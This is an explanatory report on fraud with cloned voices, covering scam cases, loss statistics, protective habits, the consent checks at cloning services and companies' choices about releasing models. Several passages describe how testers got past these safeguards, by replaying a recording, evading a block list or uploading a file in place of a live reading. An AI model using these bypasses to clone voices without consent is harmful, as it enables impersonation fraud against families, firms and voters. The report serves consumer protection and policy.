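If the bank also requires a second factor, a clone of the customer's voice is not enough to access the account. But NIST doesn't count codes that customers read and type in as resistant to phishing, because an impostor who obtains a code can pass it on to the real service. A caller who sounds like a bank employee can ask the customer for the code.

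## How cloned voices are used against people

Most frauds that use a cloned voice are older frauds with the cloned voice added. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) summarises a November 2026 alert from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about callers who pose as a grandchild in trouble. Some of them first collect details from social media, such as where family members live. The callers invent an emergency that costs money, such as bail or a car repair, and try to panic the victim into acting without checking the story. They often demand secrecy and ask for a wire transfer, cryptocurrency, an app payment or the numbers on the back of gift cards.

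A caller can pose as someone's grandson without AI. Before voice cloning, the caller had to rely on a bad line, a lot of sobbing or a grandparent who guessed a name. With a cloned voice, the caller can sound like the grandson. Caller-ID spoofing, an older technique, supports the same lie by making a false number appear on the victim's phone. The caller still insists on urgency, secrecy and an untraceable payment, as in scams without AI.

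Cloning also adds work at the start, because the fraudster needs a recording of the speaker and the phone number of someone who will act on a request in that voice. Both may be easy to find for a sheriff or a company chairman. For a private family, the fraudster has to connect a daughter's video to her mother's phone number, which takes longer than calling strangers at random.

### Calls from a relative in trouble

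*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, received one morning in May. A man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter crying, apologising and saying she was scared, then cut it off. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and told her to get dressed and leave the house.

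Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. The man eventually told her that her daughter would be released at a grocery store. When Del Mastro couldn't find her there, she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. The police are investigating, but Del Mastro doesn't expect to get the money back.

The voice spoke for only a few seconds and answered no questions, and a man did the rest of the talking. If the voice was a clone, a fraudster could have prepared the clip days earlier, without a model fast enough for conversation. The man's orders kept Del Mastro from making the call that would have exposed him.

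*AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) describes the quieter version the FTC has in mind, in which a scammer uses a grandchild's cloned voice to report a car accident and ask the grandparent to keep it secret. The scammer may have to answer questions in the cloned voice in this version, so the model's speed matters.

### Officials and executives

In October 2026, the sheriff's office in Osceola County, Florida, warned residents that criminals had cloned a real deputy's voice to demand money (Lindsay, 2026, *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents*). Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, says the voice was Steve Moser's. The scammers left a resident a voicemail in what sounded like Moser's voice and also used his picture. Cole calls Moser the sheriff, but this is probably a mistake, because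 Cole also quotes a Sheriff Chris Blackmon and links to a local report whose headline refers to a sheriff's captain.

It isn't clear how much the clone helped. Few residents would know what Moser sounds like, and any confident voice would do for the rest. Two similar schemes made money, and nothing in their outlines requires a clone. A Florida woman lost $34,000 to callers posing as law enforcement, and *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say* (Herbet, 2026) describes demands for payment over arrest warrants, jury duty and court matters. Police linked a $15,000 sheriff impersonation to inmates of Georgia prisons, according to *Georgia woman arrested in $15K Volusia County sheriff impersonation scam* (Lindsay, 2026). But a clone might still convince a resident who looks up a video of the officer before paying.

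Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports a much larger fraud in Italy, in which criminals stole €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. The criminals then phoned him, using AI to copy the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm, and confirmed the instruction. Molesini told his finance department to make a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

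Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and the authorities, who recovered about €53 million. Another €36 million passed through a network of accounts, was turned into cryptocurrency and has disappeared. The published figures don't account for the remaining €6 million or so, perhaps because of rounding or later recoveries.

The details come from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) gives the same account of a WhatsApp message and a lawyer's AI-generated voice, but the newspaper Corriere della Sera reported the story first, so the later reports may not be independent of it. The loss is well supported, but the evidence that the voice was a clone, and not a good mimic or a lawyer whom Molesini barely knew, is weaker.

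The fraudsters used the voice to support a request they had already sent in writing. A call from a respected lawyer might well reassure someone who doubts a WhatsApp message, and Molesini could reasonably have thought that a second source had confirmed the request, although the fraudsters had initiated both contacts.

Reuters also mentions an earlier case in Italy, where fraudsters mimicked a minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered. In Hong Kong in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with colleagues who were all fakes. According to Arshad, the employee was suspicious at first, but the familiar faces and voices reassured him. Because the call faked video as well as voices, the case doesn't show what a cloned voice can achieve alone.

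### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire presidential primary, Democratic voters received an automated call in a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. Barrington and colleagues put the number of recipients in the tens of thousands. The call is one of the best-documented misuses of a cloned voice because investigators identified the people who created it and the tool they used.

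Steven Kramer, a political consultant, paid Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, $150 for audio that imitated Joe Biden's voice. Carpenter made the 40-second message with ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Cloning Biden's voice didn't require a model that could work from a short sample, since many hours of his speech are public, but it had become cheaper and required less skill.

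The call also used an older trick, caller ID spoofing, to display the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party on recipients' phones. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for the spoofing, the largest penalty in the case. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, paid $1 million.

New Hampshire also charged Kramer with about two dozen crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all the charges it considered. Kramer admitted arranging the call and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, so the verdict doesn't cast doubt on whether the call used a cloned voice.

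Biden won the primary on write-in votes, so the call didn't change the result. No one knows how many people stayed home because of it. The harm can't be measured in lost money, as it can after a fraud, and a voter who later learns that the call was fake can't go back and vote.

### Work and sexual content that the speaker never agreed to

A clone can harm the person whose voice it copies without deceiving anyone. A voice actor loses work if a customer can buy a copy of their voice, even if every listener knows the copy is synthetic.

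Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two American voice actors, sued the speech company Lovo in 2024. They allege that anonymous clients on the freelance marketplace Fiverr bought recordings from them under false pretences, and that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under invented names. Lehrman says he found out when he heard a chatbot speak with his voice on a podcast. The case shows why the consent problem is wider than secret recordings, since both actors willingly recorded their voices for money but dispute what they agreed to.

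Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice actor, made a similar complaint in 2025 after recognising her voice in "Iona", a synthetic announcer on ScotRail's trains. Potter had recorded speech for the company that supplied the announcer. She says she never agreed to this use, while the company says it has a contract with her. The maker of the voice in neither dispute had to rely on a three-second clip. Professional actors are exposed because many clean recordings of their speech already exist, often held by companies they once worked for.

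In 2023, actors from the video game *Skyrim* objected to pornographic fan-made modifications in which their cloned voices spoke new dialogue. Game files contain clean, separate recordings of each character, so fans didn't have to collect voice samples elsewhere. The actors had agreed to play these characters but not to perform in pornography. A disclaimer that the voices are AI-generated would help them little, because they object to hearing themselves in such scenes at all.

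### How large the problem is

The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Earlier editions did not count AI-related complaints, so there is no previous year for comparison.

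| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of that type | AI-related losses | Share of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | 3.5% | $1.4 million | 5.2% |

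The FBI doesn't say how many of these complaints involved a cloned voice. Its closest figure is "over $5 million" for distress scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. That is about 0.6% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Some cloned voices must appear in other categories too. Business email compromise, which tricks companies into sending payments, can include a call in an executive's voice, and investment fraudsters use generated videos and voices of celebrities. But investment fraud, which makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, also includes scammers who use chatbots to write thousands of messages, so the $893 million total greatly overstates the losses from voice cloning.

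The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI, so the count may include victims who only suspect a clone, and it leaves out those who never suspect one. The breakdown by type is also incomplete, since its rows add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million.

A few large cases can change these totals. The average AI-related loss in business email compromise was about $224,000, and Fideuram's initial loss of $108 million was more than three times the American total for the year. Money is also a poor measure of some harms, such as those suffered by the 763 people who reported AI-related harassment or stalking, who lost relatively little.

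Many victims never complain to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The total is 7.1 times the FBI's, and the AI figure is also 7.1 times the FBI's $893 million. The AI estimate therefore seems to be the FBI's number multiplied by a general allowance for under-reporting. It isn't separate evidence about AI, and it assumes that victims of AI-enabled fraud are as reluctant to report it as victims of other online crime.

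A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. Of the scams that respondents reported, 12% involved AI or a deepfake, a higher share than the FBI's 2.2%. The survey also reached people who never filed a complaint, which may explain part of the gap. Respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was involved, and the 12% covers more than cloned voices.

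Companies that sell security products supply many of the more alarming numbers. Arshad quotes McAfee's finding that three seconds of audio gave an "85% match" to the speaker. This percentage means little on its own because similarity scores depend heavily on the software that computes them. CaraComp's *Deepfake Impersonation* (2026), from a company that sells face-comparison software, lists a 442% rise in voice phishing among its evidence that deepfake fraud is "everywhere". Voice phishing means scam phone calls in general, so it could rise without any use of cloned voices. The page attributes several other figures only to "our research" or "our notes".

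### How often it is really a clone

There is a good case that people blame voice cloning too readily. Long before 2023, fraudsters were faking kidnappings and calls from jailed grandchildren using only an accomplice who could scream or cry. A parent who is told that their daughter is on the line and then hears a few seconds of sobbing may mistake a stranger's voice for hers. Sobbing is the easiest thing for an accomplice to fake, but it is an odd choice for a clone because current models copy a voice less closely when they have to add strong emotion.

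Victims rarely have a recording of the call. In TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’*, a man describes a caller who sounded like his wife and said she needed a credit card to pay for petrol. His wife was at home with him at the time. He guessed that the caller was using a voice filter, because the replies came too fast for AI, and he regretted not recording the call. Fast replies no longer rule out AI, since current models can start to answer in a fraction of a second, but without the audio nobody can confirm how the voice was made. TechRadar leaves open whether the caller used generative AI.

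Some warnings are just as unclear about whether callers used voice cloning. Snowden's *Lincoln County sheriff warns of increase in impersonation scams* reports a "fast-growing AI voice scam" in which callers pose as police officers. *Palm Beach Police warn of scam callers impersonating law enforcement* (Nuñez, 2026) mentions "smartphone apps and other software", which might mean voice cloning or just caller-ID spoofing. Cole links the Osceola case to recent reports from Georgia and Pennsylvania, but acknowledges that they don't explicitly mention cloning. Victims may also find it easier to blame AI than to admit that an ordinary stranger convinced them.

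Even an honest and careful victim can mistake a human impostor for a relative. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 fake emergency calls use a clone and the rest use a human impostor. In Tang and Groh's listening test, people accepted 59% of clones as the real speaker, and 26% of real strangers with broadly similar voices. At those rates, 59 victims would recognise their relative's voice in a clone and 234 in a human impostor, so about four in five of these victims would have heard a person. With the rates from Barrington and colleagues' test, 83% for clones and 11% for strangers, the share would be just over half. These numbers are only an illustration, because a randomly chosen accomplice would sound less similar than the strangers in these tests, while panic would make victims less critical. But if clones are rare, "it sounded exactly like her" is weak evidence of cloning.

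The reply to the sceptics is that victims can fail to notice a clone as well as imagine one. The FBI argues this about investment fraud, where it thinks many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) likewise calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably true of losses to scammers who use AI in any way, but the figure is not a floor for voice cloning, because most of the money may have nothing to do with voices.

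The same listening tests also suggest that a fraudster who has a sample does far better with a clone than with a human impostor, and the Biden robocall shows that a person with no technical background can make a clone for very little money. Criminals are unlikely to have ignored this. Probably, cloned-voice fraud is real but still a small part of phone fraud, and a fair number of the individual cases in the news involved no clone. Cases with a surviving recording, like the Osceola voicemail, deserve more weight, particularly if a specialist examines the audio.

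### Calling back, and family passwords

The usual advice doesn't require people to judge whether a voice is real. Huffman recommends pausing and checking any unexpected request for money or a security code through a phone number or app they already trust. This works because the fraudster controls only the call they made. If a fraudster imitates someone's daughter, the victim can hang up and dial her saved number, which will ring her phone whatever voice or number the fraudster used.

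Del Mastro's case supports this advice, since a single call to her daughter ended the deception. But the caller kept her from making that call for five hours, which shows the advice's main weakness. A kidnapping story also gives the victim a reason to expect that her daughter won't answer. A victim who can't hang up may be able to message the relative or get someone else to ring, which is presumably why the caller asked whether anyone was with Del Mastro. A criminal could also intercept the return call by taking over the relative's phone number, a technique known as SIM swapping. The FBI received only 971 complaints about SIM swapping in 2025, so the risk is remote for most families.

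Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati who studies voices and persuasion, recommends that two people agree on a code word only they know, since a clone copies a person's speech but not their knowledge. But a frightened person may forget to ask for the word, and an impostor can say that a grandchild is too upset to remember it. Fraudsters could also get the word from a daughter by first calling her in her mother's voice. A pet's name would be a poor choice because fraudsters search social media for such details.

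A question about a shared experience can test a caller's identity without any preparation. In 2024, a caller imitated Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, in a conversation with another executive at the company. The executive became suspicious and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This is a good demonstration but only one case, and nobody records how often relatives forget to ask such a question. Support for code words and return calls comes mainly from reasoning and stories like this one, and there is little evidence of how often people remember to use them under pressure.

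Companies can make checking compulsory, so that it doesn't depend on one employee's willingness to question an order. A rule might require staff to confirm any unusual transfer by calling a number already on file, and require a second person to approve it. At Fideuram, the check would have had to apply to the chairman, since the finance department was acting on his real instructions. A rule that only required confirmation through two channels would have let the payment through, because Molesini had received both a message and a call. To expose the fraud, he or a colleague would have had to ring Messina or the lawyer.

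Neither method would have helped the voters in New Hampshire, who couldn't call the president back. They could have checked the election date and rules with the state, but the message didn't ask for anything that would normally make people check, such as money or a password. They only had to stay at home to comply.

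## Consent checks, and the models that escape them

ElevenLabs, whose software Carpenter used for the fake Biden message, could have refused to create it, because a company that runs a cloning model on its own computers receives the reference sample before any clone exists. People who run a downloaded model don't have to ask anyone. The value of a consent check therefore depends on how hard it is to fool and how easily someone who fails it can find a model without one.

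### From a ticked box to a matched voice

The weakest check is a box that users tick to declare that they have the right to clone the voice. An impostor can tick it as easily as the speaker can. Asking for details adds little. Until September 2026, for example, developers who built Speechify's voice cloning into their own software could pass its check with a made-up name and email address. A false declaration does give the company a clear reason to close the account later.

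A recorded consent statement can stop an impostor who has no recording of the target speaker saying the required words. Microsoft requires one for its custom voices. Speakers give their names and acknowledge that a named company will use recordings of them to make a synthetic voice, and Microsoft compares the voice in the statement with the voice in the other recordings. But the wording is standard, so an impostor can look it up and take as long as necessary to fake the recording.

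An unpredictable phrase removes that preparation time. Meta used one in its public demo of Audiobox, Voicebox's successor, in late 2023. Anyone who wanted to add a voice had to read aloud a prompt that changed at short intervals, so that nobody could have a recording ready. This works against an impostor who has only old recordings, because even Biden's thousands of hours of public speech probably don't include a newly generated sentence.

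The service has to check the speaker's voice as well as the words, because an impostor could upload a video of the target and then read the phrase in their own voice. To compare the two voices, it uses the same kind of speaker verification software that banks use for voice login.

### The strongest check, step by step

Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes a check that combines these parts:

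1. The developer's software sends Speechify the speaker's full name. Speechify returns a phrase that works only once, only for that developer and only for a short time.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the developer's software records it.
3. The software sends Speechify this recording along with the reference sample.
4. Speechify transcribes the recording and compares the words with the phrase it issued.
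5. Speechify compares the voice in the recording with the voice in the sample.
6. If both match, Speechify creates the clone and keeps the recording as evidence of consent. Otherwise it refuses and gives the reason, which can be the wrong words, the wrong voice or an unusable recording.

Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* points out that under these rules, permission relayed by someone else doesn't count. A producer who says an actor has agreed must still have the actor speak into a microphone.

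Speechify's check only matches one recording with another and doesn't verify the speaker's name, which the developer supplies, so a man could register as Jane Doe and clone his own voice. That matters little, since the person who agreed is still the person being copied. A more serious weakness is that the recording arrives as a file from the developer's software, and Speechify has to trust that a person spoke it into a microphone. Its listed reasons for refusal don't include synthetic speech.

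ElevenLabs' *Create a Perfect Digital Copy of Your Voice* describes a similar check for the company's Professional cloning tool, which trains a dedicated model on at least 30 minutes of speech. The user has ten seconds to read a prompt aloud, and ElevenLabs compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. After five failed attempts, the user has to ask for a manual review.

### Impostors let in, honest users turned away

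Voice matching can wrongly accept an impostor or wrongly reject an honest user. Suppose a service receives 100,000 cloning requests, 1,000 of them from impostors. If its software is wrong about 2% of the impostors and 3% of the honest users, it will accept 20 impostors and reject 2,970 honest users.

| | Requests | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users | 99,000 | 96,030 | 2,970 |
| Impostors | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

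Only 20 impostors get a clone, but the check turns away 2,970 honest users. Honest people make up three-quarters of those refused because so many more of them apply, so a company that treated every refusal as attempted fraud would be wrong most of the time.

If a stricter similarity threshold halved false acceptances to 1% and doubled false rejections to 6%, the service would stop ten more impostors and turn away another 2,970 honest users, or 297 for each additional impostor stopped. This could still be worthwhile, since an honest user loses a few minutes and a fraud victim may lose thousands of dollars. But the company loses money when rejected customers leave, whereas the fraud usually harms someone else.

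Allowing repeated attempts helps impostors as well as honest users. If the five attempts that ElevenLabs describes were independent, an impostor's chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. About 96 impostors in 1,000 would then get through instead of 20, while almost no honest user would fail all five times. Real attempts aren't independent, because a voice that is unlike the target's on the first try will probably be unlike it on the fifth, so the actual number would be between 20 and 96.

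In *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, ElevenLabs tells users who have failed every attempt that they can try again after 24 hours. It advises them to avoid background noise, speak in the same style as in their uploaded recordings and use a similar-sounding microphone. Honest users can evidently fail because of how they recorded themselves.

All these figures assume that impostors read the phrase in their own voices. An impostor can instead type the phrase into another cloning tool and submit the result. If the service's software accepted clones as often as the model that Hong and colleagues tested, between 430 and 830 of the 1,000 impostors would pass. The real figures could be quite different, since those clones weren't zero-shot and none of these services is known to use that model. A ten-second limit wouldn't stop impostors from using clones, because current models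 can start producing speech within a fraction of a second.

An impostor who gets through this way already has a clone, though the second service might offer better quality or more languages. The method still makes every service's check depend on which cloning tools people can get elsewhere.

### A consent sentence that is also the sample

*Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), published by Hugging Face, which hosts many downloadable models, proposes a "voice consent gate". A language model writes two new sentences for each speaker. One gives consent and names the cloning model, and the other is about an everyday topic, such as the weather or coffee, to add a wider range of speech sounds. The speaker reads both into a microphone, and a speech recogniser checks the words. If they match, the cloning model uses that recording as its reference sample.

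In this design, one recording serves as both consent and voice sample, so the service doesn't need to compare two voices. An impostor who reads the consent statement gets a clone of their own voice. The design is possible only because current models need so little audio. Hugging Face suggests about 20 words for the consent statement, which takes about eight seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Needing so little audio has also made it easier to clone people without their permission.

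The wording also helps inform the speaker. A random phrase shows only that someone read it, and a caller might get a person to do that by pretending to test a phone line. It is harder to trick someone into saying that they agree to have a named model clone their voice, though they still may not understand what the clone will be used for.

Hugging Face acknowledges that someone could generate the required sentences with another text-to-speech system. The model behind the gate would then be copying a clone, and its output would probably resemble the target less than that first clone did. Hugging Face also describes a variation in which the speaker gives consent and the model learns from other uploaded recordings. That might produce a better clone, but the service would again have to check that the voice in the recordings matches the voice that gave consent.

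### Identity checks and block lists

Some safeguards involve checking the customer rather than the speaker. According to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections*, everyone who uses its cloning tools must provide contact and payment information, which helps the company block accounts linked to fraud or high-risk regions. This information doesn't show whether the target speaker agreed, but it gives investigators somewhere to start and may deter people who don't want to be traced, although a criminal can use a stolen card.

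A block list instead restricts whose voice can be cloned. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes a system that detects attempts to clone the voices of prominent public figures and blocks the results. The company says the list covers hundreds of politicians and celebrities. ElevenLabs introduced the list after the Biden robocall, but a reporter soon bypassed it. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes cloning the voices of Biden and Taylor Swift on an account with an introductory price of $1 a month.

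The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six tools with the voices of eight well-known politicians for its report *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). The tools produced false statements in those voices in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%. This figure doesn't distinguish tools whose block lists failed from tools that had none.

A block list can't easily protect ordinary people, because false matches increase with its length. Suppose the software mistakes a stranger's voice for any given voice on the list once in 10,000 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, an innocent user has about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of matching at least one voice on a list of 500. With 100,000 voices, nearly every user would match at least one. The company would also have to collect voice samples from everyone it wanted to protect, which creates another consent problem.

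### What Consumer Reports found in 2025

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit organisation that tests products, examined six cloning services and published the results in March 2025. It chose free or cheap products that represented a range of safeguards. The testers took publicly available audio of a Consumer Reports employee and tried to clone the voice on each service. They also read the companies' privacy policies and sent questions to the companies, but not all of them answered.

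The testers easily made a clone with four of the six products, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman's 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Consumer Reports. With those four, users only had to declare that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or make a similar statement. The prices in the table come from NBC Miami, and the account of Descript's and Resemble AI's weaknesses comes from IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

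| Service | Consent check | Weakness | Price | Name or email enough for an account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | self-declaration | no test of consent | free | yes |
| Speechify | self-declaration | no test of consent | free | yes |
| Lovo | self-declaration | no test of consent | free | yes |
| ElevenLabs | self-declaration | no test of consent | $5 | no |
| Descript | recorded consent statement | another tool could generate the statement | free | yes |
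| Resemble AI | audio recorded in real time | accepted a recording played aloud | $1 | no |

The testers got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording of the employee instead of having the employee speak. The clone wasn't a "compelling" impersonation, according to IT Brew, perhaps because the sound had passed through a loudspeaker and a microphone. Brookman says that both Descript and Resemble AI required a specific phrase, while IT Brew and NBC Miami mention only live recording for Resemble AI. If Resemble AI did require a phrase, its software can't have checked the words properly, unless the testers' recording happened to contain them.

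NBC Miami counts five services with easily bypassed safeguards, while Consumer Reports counts four that did too little. The counts differ because of Resemble AI, which had a real safeguard that the testers bypassed. Both counts cover the same six services, which Consumer Reports picked to show a range of practices, so they don't give a percentage for the whole industry. However, a person needs only one service without a check to clone a voice without consent, and four of the six had none.

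The strongest consent check and the strongest identity check belonged to different services. Descript made it harder to clone someone else's voice but required only a name or email address to open an account. ElevenLabs asked for payment, which could help trace a customer, but took the customer's word that they had consent.

Consumer Reports recommended that companies require the speaker to read a unique script, collect credit card details, block the voices of influential people and refuse to generate phrases common in scams. It also suggested watermarks and a tool for detecting each company's own output. Its last recommendation was that companies consider supervising the cloning themselves instead of offering a do-it-yourself product. A supervisor could ask questions when something looks wrong, but the process would be slow and expensive for customers who want to correct a word in a podcast.

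### What the companies have changed since

PlayHT has closed, so its self-declaration is gone. Speechify switched off its old consent form on 23 September 2026, ten days after the date of the new version, although it normally gives developers 12 months to adapt. It said that cloning without checking the speaker's agreement was "a safety liability". The new check applies only to new clones, so one that someone made earlier with an invented name and email address may still work.

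The change also covers only the developer interface. Two months earlier, the Consumer Federation of America had criticised Speechify Studio, the company's product for making voiceovers. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students and addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, alleges that Studio showed users a script to read but accepted a recording of something else. Users could also avoid the script by uploading a file. They then had to tick a box and enter a name, which could be anyone's.

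The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the New Hampshire robocall. They also had Speechify's voices read several scam scripts, including one in which a frightened grandchild asks for $5,000 in bail. These are allegations in a complaint, not the findings of a court or regulator, but the test is specific enough for others to repeat. If the complaint is right, the consent script failed to verify consent while giving honest users the impression that Speechify was doing so.

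ElevenLabs applies different rules to its two cloning tools. ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* says users can't, even with the other person's consent. The other person has to create and verify the clone on their own account and can then share it through a private link. For Instant cloning, which needs much less audio, ElevenLabs' *Safety* mentions no such verification. It lists general safeguards, including vetting customers, blocking high-risk voices and monitoring the platform for misuse.

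This difference is easy to miss in ElevenLabs' summary of its safeguards. In its response to Consumer Reports, the company listed a "voice CAPTCHA" among the measures it already used, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. But the testers had cloned their colleague on ElevenLabs without any technical check of consent. The stricter rule covers the tool that needs at least half an hour of speech, and the speaker is the person most likely to have that much clean audio. A fraudster with a short clip would use the Instant tool anyway.

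Before Consumer Reports tested Resemble AI's consent check, the company's *Our Commitment to Consent* (2024) summed up its rule as "No permission? No voice cloning." It also pointed to Resemblyzer, the speaker verification model the company had released for anyone to use. Six months later, Consumer Reports published its successful bypass of the consent check. Researchers also use Resemblyzer to score clones, so a person preparing a fake consent recording can test the recording against the same kind of software before submitting it.

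### Speakers who cannot read a phrase aloud

The strongest checks exclude some of the people with the best reasons to clone a voice. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Her doctors used OpenAI's Voice Engine, which needs a 15-second sample, to recreate her voice from a video she had recorded for a school project. She might not have been able to read a fresh phrase for such a check, and her changed speech might not have matched the old video.

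A patient who can no longer speak can still agree in writing or through a communication device. Someone then has to confirm that the patient agreed and that the old recording is of the patient. A doctor who knows the patient can do this much better than speaker verification software. Speechify's rule against relayed permission would exclude the doctor, while ElevenLabs' manual review could allow such a case. A fraudster can also claim to represent a sick relative, so reviewers would need more evidence than an email.

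People who know they are going to lose their speech can record their consent along with their voice samples. Consent does not by itself settle who may use the clone, or for what, once the speaker can no longer easily object. The recorded statement could name the permitted users and purposes.

A dead person cannot read the consent phrase, so a service must either refuse or rely on someone else's word. A relative may want to hear a parent's voice again, and a film company may want an actor to finish a role, but neither can supply the speaker's consent unless the speaker gave it before dying. PlayHT's demonstration with Steve Jobs's voice could not have passed any live check. Documents from an estate can show that the heirs agreed, but their consent is not the speaker's.

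### Taking consent back

Consent checks test whether a speaker agreed on the day of the recording. A speaker who later changes their mind has to find out where the clone is and then get the service to delete it. Speechify's new check makes this slightly harder by no longer requiring developers to supply the speaker's email address. The evidence of consent is now a name and a recording, with no way to contact the speaker if the clone is misused.

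ElevenLabs' rule for Professional clones works better here, because the clone belongs to the speaker's account and other people use it through a shared link. In principle, the speaker could stop sharing it without asking the person using it. If a customer had made the clone on their own account, the speaker would need the customer to cooperate or the company to step in.

A hosted service can at least stop a clone from being used quickly. When PlayHT closed, its customers lost their clones. But deleting a clone doesn't remove the audio it has already produced, so an audiobook or advertisement made with it can stay in circulation for years.

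Someone using a downloaded zero-shot model may have no separate clone to delete, only the reference sample. The speaker can ask the user to delete that recording but can't check whether the user has kept another copy. If the sample came from a public video, the user can download it again.

### Who withheld their models, and who released them

Meta withheld Voicebox, which delayed public access to one particularly good design but not to zero-shot cloning in general. Meta did publish the method, and F5-TTS, a downloadable model with the same basic design, followed sixteen months later. Simpler cloning models, such as YourTTS, could be downloaded even before Voicebox. The start-up Coqui released XTTS, which could also clone a voice from a short clip, in September 2023, three months after Meta's announcement.

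OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. It kept the model private but used it in public products, starting with preset voices based on professional actors. In early 2024 a small group of partners was testing custom voices. They had to get the original speaker's explicit and informed consent and tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also added watermarks and monitored how partners used the model.

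OpenAI said that any wide release should come with a list of blocked voices and a check that the speaker is knowingly adding their voice. In June 2024, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), Voice Engine was still not widely available. GPT-4o, a newer model that produces speech directly, can also clone voices, but OpenAI restricted it to preset voices so the public could not choose whose voice it copied.

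In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model for generating long conversations between several speakers, with its code and trained parameters. In early September it took the code down, saying that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. By then others had copied it, and the licence let them share their copies. When Microsoft released a smaller, faster version in December, it supplied the voices preprocessed and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the company.

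In March 2026, Mistral, a French AI company, released the parameters of Voxtral TTS and a set of preset voices, but not the encoder that converts a new recording into the form the model needs. Mistral's hosted service can clone a voice, but the downloadable version can't as supplied. This is a more precise restriction than withholding the whole model, because people can still study it and run it on their own computers. A skilled developer might be able to train a replacement encoder, but most fraudsters couldn't.

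| Date | Model | What the developer released | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Voicebox | paper and sample recordings | model and code |
| March 2024 | Voice Engine | custom voices for selected partners | the model and wider access to cloning |
| June 2024 | E2 TTS | paper and sample recordings | the model |
| October 2024 | F5-TTS | code and trained parameters | nothing needed for cloning |
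| August 2025 | VibeVoice | code and trained parameters | nothing at first, then the code |
| March 2026 | Voxtral TTS | trained parameters and preset voices | the encoder for new voices |

Some companies that require consent on their own services have also released models that people can use without it. In 2025, Resemble AI published Chatterbox, a cloning model that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face names Chatterbox in the example sentences for its consent gate. A developer who uses the gate asks the speaker for permission before Chatterbox copies the voice, but other developers can leave the gate out.

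### Whether withholding a model helps

The best argument for withholding a model is that a release can't be undone. Speechify could replace a weak check for all its developers on a single date, and ElevenLabs can add a voice to its block list after discovering abuse. Microsoft had no such control over the copies of VibeVoice. A developer that isn't sure how people will use a model can withhold it and still release it later.

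Delaying a release can also give banks time to replace voice login and people time to learn that a familiar voice on the phone may be fake. OpenAI used its preview to urge banks to phase out voice authentication and to call for public education and better ways of tracing audio. The delay helps only if institutions use the time and nobody else releases a comparable model in the meantime.

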